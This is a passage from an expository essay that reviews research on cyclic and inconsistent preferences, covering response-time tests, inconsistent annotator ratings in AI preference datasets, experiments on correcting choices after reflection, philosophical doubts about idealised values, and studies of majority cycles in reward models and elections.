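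The model can be used to detect real cycles as well as to attribute apparent ones to error. In another made-up example, someone answers in 200 rounds. The shares sum to 1.8, which satisfies the triangle inequality, but the same cycle appears in 71 rounds. A model that allows only coherent preferences fits badly, even with an error rate of 50% on one pair. A model in which the person truly holds the cycle in 66% of rounds and ranks A above C above B in the rest fits almost perfectly, with error rates of about 20%.

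The two approaches differ over when preferences can change. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person may use a new ranking for every question, so two answers in the same round are independent. Birnbaum thinks the available data fit independent errors better than independent choices. But if people change their minds within a round, the true-and-error model will count some of those changes as errors.

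### Why choice frequencies are not enough

Ranyard and colleagues reanalysed the choices from Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it. They compared transitive models with two models that allow cycles. In one, people ignore differences below some threshold, as Tversky suggested. In the other, people weigh the difference in prizes against the difference in chances of winning, and a large difference can count for more or less than the sum of the smaller differences that make it up.

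A model that predicts cycles fitted best for two thirds of the participants for whom the models made predictions. But for five of Tversky's subjects, a transitive model and one that allows cycles both fit the choices well. Such a comparison also depends on which models it includes, and a better transitive model might be missing.

*Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability* (Fosgerau and Rehbeck, 2023) proves that, for a large class of models, choice frequencies cannot show whether a person's cycles are noise. In its account of nontransitive choice, the appeal of an option depends on the values of all the options available, and people choose each option in proportion to its appeal. The main restriction is a monotonicity condition, which implies that people never choose an option less often when its value rises and the other values stay the same.

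They show that a transitive model can produce exactly the same frequencies. In this model each option a has a fixed value v(a), and the person decides how often to pick each one by maximising

sum over options a of v(a) × p(a) − C(p)

where p(a) is the probability of picking a, and C(p) is a cost that depends on all the probabilities. Someone might pick the less valuable of two options more often because always picking the better one would take too much effort.

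The proof treats each set of options separately, so the cost may differ from pair to pair in whatever way fits the choices. Such a model is transitive, but it explains a cycle only by assuming suitable costs. Researchers can reject it as implausible, but they cannot refute it with choice frequencies alone. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using other data, such as brain scans or the time people take to decide.

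### Response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to test whether errors cause cycles. People usually choose more slowly and make more errors when they like the options almost equally. If errors caused most cycles, most cycles should include at least one slow choice.

The first supervisor's choices show how response times help. Suppose the nearest place is worth 2 points to her, the next nearest 1 and the furthest 0. She prefers A to B by 1 point on Mondays and Fridays, but prefers B to A by 2 points on Wednesdays. She therefore chooses A more often but chooses B faster, so we can't conclude that she prefers A overall. All three places are worth 1 point to her on average.

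To conclude that someone prefers x to y, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require that, for every time limit t, the person chooses x within t at least as often as they choose y within t:

X(t) ≥ Y(t)

Here X(t) is the fraction of the times the person faces the pair that they pick x within time t, and Y(t) is the same fraction for y. Suppose someone picks x 12 times and y 8 times, but makes 6 of the x choices and 7 of the y choices in less than a second. The condition fails because Y(t) is greater than X(t) at one second. If the condition holds at every t and X(t) is greater than Y(t) at some t, the preference is strict.

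To see why this works, let d be x's lead over y at the moment of choice. Noise makes d vary, and the person chooses x when d is positive and y when it is negative. Bigger leads produce faster choices, so choosing x within t means d is above some number k, and choosing y within t means d is below −k. The condition therefore requires d to be above k at least as often as it is below −k, for every k, so the average of d cannot be negative. If the noise averages out to zero, this average is the person's underlying preference.

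The noise can be lopsided and differ from pair to pair. A mixture of rankings cannot produce a strict cycle under this test, because x's average lead over y is the difference between their average values, and options can always be ranked by their average values.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to two existing experiments with gambles. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each. In the other, 30 people lay in a brain scanner and made each of ten comparisons 20 times. One of the 30, subject 27, made these choices:

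| Chosen gamble | Rejected gamble | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 41% chance of $400 | 38% chance of $425 | 65% |
| 38% chance of $425 | 35% chance of $450 | 90% |
| 35% chance of $450 | 41% chance of $400 | 60% |

The response times met the condition on all three pairs, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that this cycle reflects the subject's preferences. It runs opposite to the cycles Tversky found. The subject twice gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up the better chance for the larger prize. Subject 26's choices also formed a cycle, with shares of 55%, 80% and 60%, but the response times failed the condition on the last pair, so this cycle may have been noise.

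The test often can't classify a possible cycle, because every preference around the cycle has to meet the condition. The researchers could classify 21% of possible cycles in the larger experiment and 54% in the smaller one. Of these, an average of 19.2% per person in the larger experiment and 13.8% in the smaller one were nontransitive. Individuals ranged from 2% to 40% in the larger experiment and from none to 50% in the smaller one. The test confirmed 19% of the apparent cycles in majority choices in the larger experiment and 40% in the smaller one, and the rest could be noise or real.

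Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this conclusive evidence of nontransitive preferences, which seems too strong. The theorem applies to a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but researchers have to estimate these from a few choices. Subject 27's 60% is 12 choices out of 20, and someone choosing by coin toss would pick that option at least as often a quarter of the time.

The assumption that slow choices are closer to indifference may also fail. The average choice took 2.0 seconds in the larger experiment when there was no time limit, and 1.5 seconds in the smaller one. Suppose someone usually takes a shortcut and picks the bigger prize at a glance, but sometimes stops to weigh the chances and then picks the other gamble. The test would count the quick choices as the person's preference, although that person might well say that the slow ones were better.

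The results are still hard to explain as random error or distraction. Distracted people usually take longer, and the share of nontransitive cases did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of sessions. Most likely, some people have stable tendencies to choose in cycles, at least when they decide within a couple of seconds.

### People with no preference to measure

All these methods assume that people either prefer one option or are indifferent, and that the difficulty is finding out which. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that people who have no preference may pick each option about half the time when forced to choose. Small samples of such choices often contain majority cycles by chance.

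*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that the same problem affects the judgements used to train AI systems. It cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers "non-attitudes". They come from people who have no opinion but answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. A preference that someone constructs when asked is different, because it at least reflects something the person cares about.

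Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbots' responses from 0 to 100, and found 44 cases in which the same person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps finding it balanced one time and evasive the other. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences and only one case as an unstable but genuine preference. These percentages do not apply to annotators' ratings in general, because the cases were selected for their inconsistency.

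They also studied moral judgements in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. No prompt is repeated exactly, but some pairs ask for much the same thing in different words. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. Across three such pairs, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

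These inconsistencies do not simply average out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict (harmful or not) changed for 18.6% of prompts.

However, the new verdicts may not be better. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so removing inconsistent people may partly mean removing lenient ones. A lenient annotator can have a real moral view and still use the scale unevenly. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing such people or giving their ratings less weight would improve a reward model.

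Attention checks would miss some of these annotators, since people who passed them were still inconsistent. Demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small share of the questions for each annotator, which would cost far less than repeating them all. This would show whose answers are unstable, but those annotators would still have to say whether they had changed their minds, made a mistake or never had a view.

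## Whether reflection removes cycles and leads to one answer

Someone whose choices conflict may have made a mistake, changed their mind or meant every choice. The simplest way to find out is to show them the conflict and let them choose again. If cycles are mistakes, most people should want to remove theirs, and should end up with a ranking they would reach again through a different process of reflection.

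### Arguments and money pumps

*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes the pioneering experiment, which Kenneth MacCrimmon ran with business executives in 1968. The executives made choices, read arguments for and against five principles of rational choice, and discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. They could then change their choices. Most choices fitted the principles, either from the start or after the discussion. Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon might have unintentionally steered the executives. Tversky got a similar result in a small part of his 1969 study, where students who had chosen in cycles endorsed transitivity once he pointed out the cycles.

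In 1974 Slovic and Tversky used written arguments instead of conversation. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem with imaginary prizes. Those who had broken Savage's sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for breaking it. When they chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. In another experiment, people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, yet most followed the principle in Allais's problem.

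The economists Humphrey and Kruse later repeated the test with real payments, and Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, regard the original finding as confirmed. Of 147 participants, 60 broke the principle at first, and 32 of them changed their choices to follow it after reading the argument for it. But of the 87 who had followed the principle, 33 broke it after reading the argument against it, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61. An experimenter who had presented only one of the arguments could have reported a clear shift towards the principle or away from it, depending on which argument they used.

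People can also discover a conflict in their preferences by losing money. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Chu and Chu, 1990) reports running money pumps on people with preference reversals. For example, someone might prefer the safer of two bets but price it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. An exploiter can sell them the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.50, leaving them with neither bet and $1.50 poorer. The reversals subsided when people were exploited this way. Repeated auctions can have a similar effect. In one experiment, people's bids conflicted with their choices in the first round but generally agreed with them after five.

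These results support Plott's prediction that inconsistencies fade with experience, but they are weaker support for his claim that people discover preferences they had all along. Someone can stop the losses by lowering the price they put on the riskier bet, raising the price they put on the safer one, or choosing to play the riskier one. Losing money gives them a reason to make their answers consistent, but it doesn't show them which answer was wrong.

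### Letting people choose their own rules

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked participants, without giving them arguments, which rules they wanted their choices to follow. Any later conflict would then be between two of a participant's own decisions. The main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants considered eighteen rules, one at a time, and could accept each rule or keep the choice for themselves. Coloured circles stood for gambles with prizes from $0 to $30, but participants did not know which gambles. Under the transitivity rule, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would choose A over C for them.

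At the end of the session, the experimenters picked one decision at random and paid the participant based on it. If they picked the decision about the transitivity rule, a participant who had accepted the rule played the actual gamble it selected, while one who had declined it chose a gamble themselves. Accepting a rule therefore meant giving up some control, which most people dislike.

Participants might still accept rules to please the experimenters or to save effort. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included six "control axioms", each the opposite of a standard rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would get C over A, which completes a cycle. Another six rules were meaningless and made the pairs of opposites harder to notice. Transitivity was accepted by 83% of participants, and its opposite by 11%.

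In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles that earlier researchers had used to produce violations of the rules. Forty-three percent of those who had accepted transitivity broke it. Across all the rules, participants who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who had declined it.

In the third stage, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the rule beside the choices that broke it and an explanation of the choices the rule would have produced. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The revised decisions could also count for payment. The table shows what they did with three of the rules and their opposites. "Other changes" covers people who changed their choices and either still broke the rule or dropped it.

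| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Opposite of independence | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Opposite of irrelevant alternatives | 42 | 14% | 43% | 38% | 5% |

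Independence is the condition in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that Allais's problem tests. The irrelevant-alternatives rule, a single-person relative of Arrow's condition, requires that someone who picks an option from a set of three also picks it when one of the others is removed.

Participants corrected 27 of the 41 violations of transitivity, and they dropped the rule and kept their choices in only 2 cases. Nobody rearranged their choices into a cycle to satisfy the opposite rule, so obedience alone cannot explain the corrections. But because the sample is small, the true rate of correction could plausibly be anywhere from about half to four fifths.

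The result for independence is much less clear. People corrected only about a third of the violations and left almost half alone. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested independence online with 500 people, who changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Those corrections show no more than a general willingness to follow rules.

### How much depends on the method

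Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled all the violations, which gave more weight to rules with more questions and to people with more violations. Bayle and colleagues looked at each rule separately, averaged each person's corrections, and found that people corrected violations of a standard rule significantly more often than violations of its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

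They then repeated the experiment online with 451 Americans, using only the irrelevant-alternatives rule. People who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is real but far smaller than in the laboratory. In this sample, 78% accepted the rule and 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% accepted both, which suggests that many participants were not paying close attention.

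Bayle and colleagues did not repeat the test for transitivity, because too few people accept its opposite and then break it. They also doubt that all the original violations were considered choices. In two of the three sets of gambles that tested transitivity, one gamble was clearly the best, with higher average winnings and less risk of a bad result, so anyone who formed a cycle there was probably not concentrating. The 66% may therefore partly measure how often people correct a slip when they see it, which is less surprising than people giving up a cycle they had thought about.

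Herweg and colleagues designed an experiment that gave people a better reason to keep their cycles. One set of gambles was:

- a 40% chance of €24, and otherwise €5
- a 70% chance of €14, and otherwise €3
- €9 for certain.

Someone who wants to avoid regret may prefer the certain €9 to the €14 gamble, the €14 gamble to the €24 gamble, and the €24 gamble to the certain €9. Two of the displays showed what both gambles would pay for each number the computer might draw, so participants could see what they might regret missing.

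Herweg and colleagues also changed the way people reflected. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and left out the control axioms, because absurd rules might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. Participants, including those who had declined a rule, reviewed all their choices related to it at once, even the choices that already followed it. Benjamin and colleagues had criticised Nielsen and Rehbeck's design on similar grounds, arguing that a simple rule is seductive and that nothing on the screen reminded people why they might want to break it.

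With these changes, 68% of 237 participants accepted transitivity and 28% broke it at least once. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up accepting the rule, and intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and ended up declining it. They set aside all other patterns as unclear. Of the clear violations of transitivity, 73% were intentional. When they included only people who had accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the figure fell to 43%. Another 112 people saw the gambles in Nielsen and Rehbeck's plainer format, without the side-by-side payments, and 83% of their clear violations were intentional.

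Both ways of counting have a bias. Leaving out people who decline a rule removes those most likely to break it on purpose. But including them assumes that they reject the rule, when they may have declined it because they like making their own choices or expect to follow it without help. Changing nothing was also the easiest option in Herweg and colleagues' experiment, because participants had to press a button before they could revise anything. Someone who declined the rule, broke it and then left their choices unchanged to finish quickly would count as breaking it intentionally.

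People often leave even plain mistakes uncorrected. Another of Nielsen and Rehbeck's rules was to choose a gamble if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level as the alternative. Hardly anyone would reject this rule on purpose, and 90% of participants accepted it, yet they left 49% of their violations unchanged and fixed only 29%. Fatigue was probably part of the reason. In a version where declining a rule cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts unchanged at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last. Bayle and colleagues add that rules about mixtures of gambles are hard to follow, so people may not recognise a violation even with the explanation in front of them. Transitivity is easier to understand, so someone who keeps a cycle is more likely to be doing so knowingly.

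### Ranking retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues used larger but imaginary sums. They asked 596 students at Cornell University to choose between investments that would determine how much they could spend each year after the age of 65. In one version, students could have $100,000 a year for certain or an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000. Each student compared five plans in pairs, in three formats. The researchers looked for cycles within each format.

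When a student's choices formed a cycle, the computer told the student that it could not work out how to rank the plans involved. The student could then number them from best to worst or tick a box refusing to rank them. Later the students had a second round of corrections. Two to four weeks afterwards, 237 of them returned and repeated the whole procedure.

Among these 237 students, cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible number at the start to 5.3% by the end of the second session. But most of this fall follows from the method, because ranking the plans removed any cycle among them, even if the student ranked them at random. Students were free to choose whether to rank the plans, and they did so 73% of the time. Not all of them had thought beforehand that cycles were absurd. When asked before the exercise about a game-show winner whose preferences among three prizes formed a cycle, 54% said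 they could imagine feeling the same way.

The corrections carried over only partly to the next session. The average number of cycles, out of a possible three, fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but was back at 0.8 when the students returned. It then fell to 0.2. Most students faced different sums the second time, so these were often new cycles, which removing the earlier ones had done little to prevent.

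The students' explanations suggest that some of them had no existing preference for reflection to uncover. When they refused to rank plans, they said 46% of the time that they didn't know which they preferred, and only 15% of the time that the plans were equally good. When they revised choices that conflicted between formats, they said they had made a mistake in 46% of cases, and that answering the questions had changed what they wanted in 38%.

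One kind of conflict did not become less common. Some students chose differently between the same two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe plan. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. The students may have cared about what they had given up, as regret theory would suggest. But Benjamin and colleagues tested one theory of this kind, and it did not fit the students' choices, because about as many became more cautious as became bolder.

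Students might have corrected their choices because they thought the researchers expected it. As a check, the researchers asked them to reconsider pairs of choices that already agreed, and the students changed these only 1.9% of the time. This rules out a habit of changing answers whenever asked, but not a wish to look consistent. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their wording hinted at an error, because the screen told students that they had chosen one plan in one question "but" the other plan in another.

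### What small gambles can show

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants earned about $14 each, half of it for turning up. When so little depends on a choice, a person loses almost nothing by giving up a cycle and may be happy to let a rule decide. One participant in the online experiment wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the hardest, and that they had changed them all to follow it. This person seems to have used the rule to settle choices they were unsure about, rather than to recover a preference they had overlooked.

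Gambles for money are also unusually easy to put in order. People prefer more money to less, and if they are unsure which of two gambles to take, they can work out the average winnings. Mr. S. can't compare a higher rank with a higher salary that way. Temkin's audiences would have even less to go on if asked to reconsider their answers about torture and mosquito bites. The retirement plans were closer to a decision that matters, but nobody had to live on the result, and most of the students were about twenty.

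Experiments with simple gambles can show whether people treat a cycle in their preferences as a mistake when they have no strong reason to keep it. Many do, at least in a laboratory. If an annotator prefers the first of three short poems to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, a developer could reasonably expect the annotator to rank them if asked. The experiments give little indication of what people would do about a cycle that came from values they cared about, or whether a ranking they gave for the sake of consistency would mean anything to them.

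### Where a cycle breaks

When someone compares three options in pairs, with no ties, their answers can form eight patterns, of which two are cycles and six are rankings. Someone with a cycle can reach three of the rankings by changing one answer and the other three by changing two. So if reflection guarantees only consistency, it removes the cycles but leaves all six rankings possible.

The order in which people think about their preferences could decide which ranking they reach. Suppose someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A treats two of these preferences as settled and works out the third by transitivity:

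| Preferences treated as settled | Conclusion | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A over C | A, B, C |
| B over C, C over A | B over A | B, C, A |
| C over A, A over B | C over B | C, A, B |

The reasoning in each row is valid. If Mr. S. starts with the two comparisons in which he favoured the higher rank, he concludes that he should take the full professorship, job A. If he starts with his preference for C over A, which he based on the extra $1,000, and his preference for A over B, he concludes that he should take the assistant professorship, job C.

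The most direct test would lead people with the same cycle through it from different starting points and compare the results. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not do this, and they counted a correction as a success whichever choice the person changed. Bayle and colleagues faced this problem with the irrelevant-alternatives rule. In the original experiment, one choice between two gambles could conflict with several choices among three. A participant could restore consistency by changing the single choice or all the others, and it was hard to tell which change meant the participant was admitting a mistake. Bayle and colleagues altered the gambles so that each conflict was separate from the others, but participants could still resolve it by changing either of two choices.

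Benjamin and colleagues came closest to testing this by comparing the answers that students gave in the two sessions. If reflection were uncovering settled preferences, the two sets of answers should have agreed more after the corrections than before. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1% to 72.2%. For students who faced the same sums both times, it rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.

These students therefore still disagreed with themselves on about 22% of choices after two rounds of reflection in each session. Someone with a fixed ranking who picked the wrong option 13% of the time would disagree with themselves about as often (2 × 0.13 × 0.87). Mistakes that frequent are common in experiments, but less likely just after people have reviewed their conflicting choices. It is more likely that some students settled on different rankings in the two sessions. Still, the small rise in agreement is evidence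 that reflection made the students' preferences a little more stable.

Changing how people reflect can also change their conclusions. Humphrey and Kruse's participants moved in opposite directions depending on which argument they read. Benjamin and colleagues describe two experiments on risky choices that affect how many people live or die. When people saw the outcomes described both as lives saved and as lives lost, the share who took the risk fell between the shares for each description alone. McNeil, Pauker and Tversky, who ran one of these experiments, concluded that if someone chooses differently under the two descriptions, those choices alone do not show what that person prefers. Benjamin and colleagues looked for a tendency among their students to move towards the answers they gave when the question was simplest, but did not find one.

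### Whether full information would settle the matter

Perhaps the students needed more than an hour or so of reflection. Brandt and Railton appealed to the judgement of fully informed people, but several philosophers have objected that even full information need not lead to one answer.

J. David Velleman argued in 1988, in reply to Brandt, that the same facts can be presented vividly in more than one way. A surgeon's diagram and a patient's diary could describe one operation with equal accuracy and leave a reader with different feelings about it. Brandt's test doesn't specify which to use. Showing the person both doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how much time to spend on each and which to show last.

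David Sobel raised a related difficulty in 1994. To compare two lives properly, a person would need to know what it is like to live each one, and written reports might not be enough. But living one life changes how the next one feels. Someone who has tried many ways of life can no longer find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has never known any other. The order of the experiences would matter, as it does in the table of rankings. Wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end would keep the experiences separate, but the person who finally remembered them all might be overwhelmed, and there is no obvious reason to trust their judgement.

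In 1995 Connie Rosati added that people always judge from a point of view that depends on their character as well as their knowledge. A timid person and a bold one can know the same facts about a dangerous career and respond differently. To appreciate every life fully, an advisor would have to take up points of view that one person cannot hold at the same time. If the information changed the advisor's character, the original person could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should count.

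Railton's advisor avoids part of this problem by advising the person as they are now. This works less well when the person is deciding which character to develop, because the bold advisor and the timid one may both want the best for that person and still disagree.

Joe Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) that if what someone should value depends on what an idealised version of them would value, there may be many ways of idealising them, leading to different values, and no fact about which way is correct. The person could use their present values to choose, but idealisation was meant to improve those values. They could reflect on which way to choose, but they would then have to decide how to do that reflection. Carlsmith concludes that at some point people may have to decide what to value, because there is nothing further to discover.

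One reply is to keep only the conclusions that every reasonable way of reflecting would reach. Most people would still prefer health to illness under any of these procedures, and Ron would still want the medicine that cures his pneumonia. But when preferences form a cycle, this can leave very few conclusions. The three rankings in the table disagree about every pair; for example, two put A above B and one puts B above A. Keeping only what they share would leave A, B and C unranked, as the transitive core does.

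Another reply accepts that there are several endpoints and leaves the choice to the person. If Mr. S. thinks carefully, takes job C and is content with how he reached the decision, it would be odd to tell him he was wrong because he might have started with rank and taken job A. On this view, reflection gives a decision its authority even when it could have led to a different one. The reply is convincing when people reflect for themselves, but much less so when someone else chooses the arguments, the order of the questions or when to stop, because that person may have chosen the answer.

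## Whether majorities form cycles in practice

Even if everyone reflected until they had a ranking, majorities could still form a cycle, as they do in the Condorcet paradox. Mathematical models suggest that such cycles are common, but researchers who look for them among voters have found almost none.

### Cycles among random rankings

In the simplest model, each voter's ranking is random. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can have 216 combinations of rankings (6 × 6 × 6). Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if one voter ranks the options ABC, another BCA and another CAB, which can happen in six ways. The opposite cycle can also happen in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. With very many voters, the chance is about 8.8%.

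Cycles become much more likely as the number of options grows. Suppose we sort 30 options into ten groups of three. If rankings are random, each group independently has a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that at least one does is 44%. With 300 options, it is over 99%. The true chances are higher because cycles can also include options from different groups.

Liu and colleagues extend this result to a model in which some options are better than others. A fixed number of annotators, at least three, each rank a language model's responses to a prompt. Every response has a weight, and each annotator ranks from the top down, picking each next response with probability proportional to its weight. If all the weights lie between two fixed limits, the chance of a majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The chance that one response beats all the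 others falls towards zero. With three annotators, it roughly halves each time the number of responses quadruples.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their model is closer to random rankings than it may appear. The rankings are completely random if all the weights are equal, and even if the weights differ, the limits on them mean that more and more responses are about equally good as the number of responses grows. The annotators have no lasting differences in taste, since they all draw their rankings from the same probabilities.

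In this model, the chance that an annotator prefers x to y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Unless some weights are equal, the majority in a large enough group will therefore almost always prefer the response with the higher weight, so there will be no cycle. For example, if three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, three annotators form a cycle 2.5% of the time, but 101 annotators do so less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem shows that a small panel judging many responses will almost certainly produce a cycle, but it doesn't show that the wider population has one.

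### McKelvey's theorem

Cycles can also arise without any randomness when options differ in more than one respect. Suppose three people are deciding how much their town should spend on parks and on schools. Each person's ideal budget is a point on a graph, and we assume they prefer budgets closer to that point. If the three points form a triangle, every budget loses to another one. This is because if a budget is not on the line through two people's ideal points, moving it to the nearest point on that line brings it closer to both of them, and they outvote the third person. No budget is on all three of these lines, so there is always a pair who would vote for such a move.

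Majorities can even move the budget somewhere that everyone dislikes. If a budget is reflected across the line through two people's ideal points, its mirror image is as far from both points as the original was. A budget just short of the mirror image is slightly closer to both, so it wins both their votes. Repeating this with each pair in turn carries the budget further outside the triangle. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that, with two or more dimensions, majority votes can lead from almost any starting point to any other, unless the ideal points have a special symmetry. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, note that this symmetry is very unlikely in a large election.

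However, McKelvey's theorem shows only that such a series of votes exists. It assumes that someone can propose any budget, whereas an election offers a few parties with more or less fixed positions. A language model can write a huge variety of responses, so repeatedly training one to beat its latest version is closer to McKelvey's case than an election is.

### A study of 253 elections

Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys taken after 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries, from 1996 to 2021. More than 420,000 people had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an eleven-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as ties and putting unrated parties last. They then worked out which party or candidate a majority preferred in each pair.

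They found no parliamentary election in which a cycle prevented an overall winner, and only one such presidential election, in Peru in 2011. They also looked for cycles lower in the rankings. Of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five (0.06%) formed a cycle. Random rankings would have produced about 700.

The cycle in Peru probably came from the sample of people surveyed. To measure the uncertainty in each election, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples at random from the people surveyed, allowing the same person to appear more than once. Only 26% of the samples from Peru contained a cycle. When they weighted respondents to correct for groups of voters who were missing from the survey, none of the samples contained a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo beat every other candidate in 97% of them.

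The overall result also held when Barbaro and Kurella replaced each missing rating with the median rating for that party, and when they added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which broke the ties. A few elections remain less certain. For example, cycles appeared in 11% of the samples from Iceland's 2003 election, though in only 2% after the random numbers broke the ties. Weighting made the result for Croatia's 2007 election less certain, with cycles in 11% of the weighted samples.

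A cycle can be unlikely even when results are close. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 people to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing the first two results would create a cycle. But a voter pushes both results that way only by ranking GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, and only about 50 of the 938 people surveyed did so.

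The study cannot detect cycles in one person's preferences. Someone who gives three parties 7, 5 and 2 points has ranked them, even if their choices between pairs of parties would have formed a cycle. Barbaro and Kurella cite a German survey in which rankings based on ratings closely matched the rankings people gave directly, but a direct ranking cannot contain a cycle either. The study therefore shows that majorities rarely form cycles when everyone has a coherent ranking of a few parties, though earlier researchers found probable cycles in Denmark's 1994 election and the 2016 American presidential election.

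### Why voters rarely form cycles

The usual explanation is that voters judge parties by their position between left and right. Majority cycles are impossible if all preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each voter has a favourite position and likes parties less the further they are from it in either direction. Take three parties called Left, Centre and Right. Anyone who prefers Left to Centre must like Left best, and so also prefers Left to Right. If a majority prefers Left to Centre, the same people therefore form a majority for Left over Right. This rules out a cycle in which Left beats Centre, Centre beats Right and Right beats Left. Swapping Left and Right in the argument rules out the opposite cycle.

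The argument also covers larger numbers of parties, because Liu and colleagues show that any majority cycle contains a cycle of three, provided no two parties are tied. The overall winner is the favourite party of the median voter, the middle voter when voters are ordered from left to right by favourite party. The median voter and everyone to their right prefer this party to any party further left, and the same holds in the other direction.

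Real voters only roughly fit this description. Barbaro and Kurella found that people usually gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position between left and right. But in 83% of elections, they needed two or three dimensions to account for the ratings, which is the setting McKelvey's theorem deals with. With only a few parties, it may be enough to prevent cycles if most people don't rank the middle one last. In the Dutch example, fewer than 20% ranked D66 below both the VVD and GroenLinks. A single score also works fairly well under these conditions, and 93.4% of the parties and candidates with the highest Borda score beat all their rivals in pairwise votes.

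*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) measures how close a group is to being single-peaked. It finds the ordering of the options along which the most people have single-peaked preferences, and records the share of people who do. With three options and no ties, this share is always at least two thirds, and the three voters in the Condorcet paradox have exactly that minimum. In simulations with 101 voters, groups with a higher share were more likely to have an overall winner.

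However, only a single-peaked share of 100% guarantees that there is no cycle. Suppose 49 people rank the options ABC, 49 rank them CAB and 2 rank them BCA. The first two groups never put A last, so 98% of the rankings are single-peaked along a line with A in the middle. Majorities still form a cycle, because 98 people prefer A to B, 51 prefer B to C and 51 prefer C to A.

### Whether discussion helps

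List and colleagues also tested Miller's suggestion that discussion can make preferences more single-peaked. They used data from Deliberative Polls, in which researchers interview a random sample of people and then invite them to spend a weekend discussing an issue. Participants read balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. The researchers interview them again at the end.

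Discussion could help by leading people to see the options in the same way. List and colleagues give the example of choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power. Participants might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleanest and most expensive. If they come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and the environment, they can place the options on a line in that order. Someone who cares most about the environment might then rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost might rank them in reverse. They still disagree, but their preferences are single-peaked along the same line.

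Preferences generally became closer to single-peaked after the discussions. The change was larger for issues that had received less public attention, and for people who seemed to have learned and thought more. Participants did not generally agree more about which option was best, so discussion can reduce the risk of a cycle without producing a consensus.

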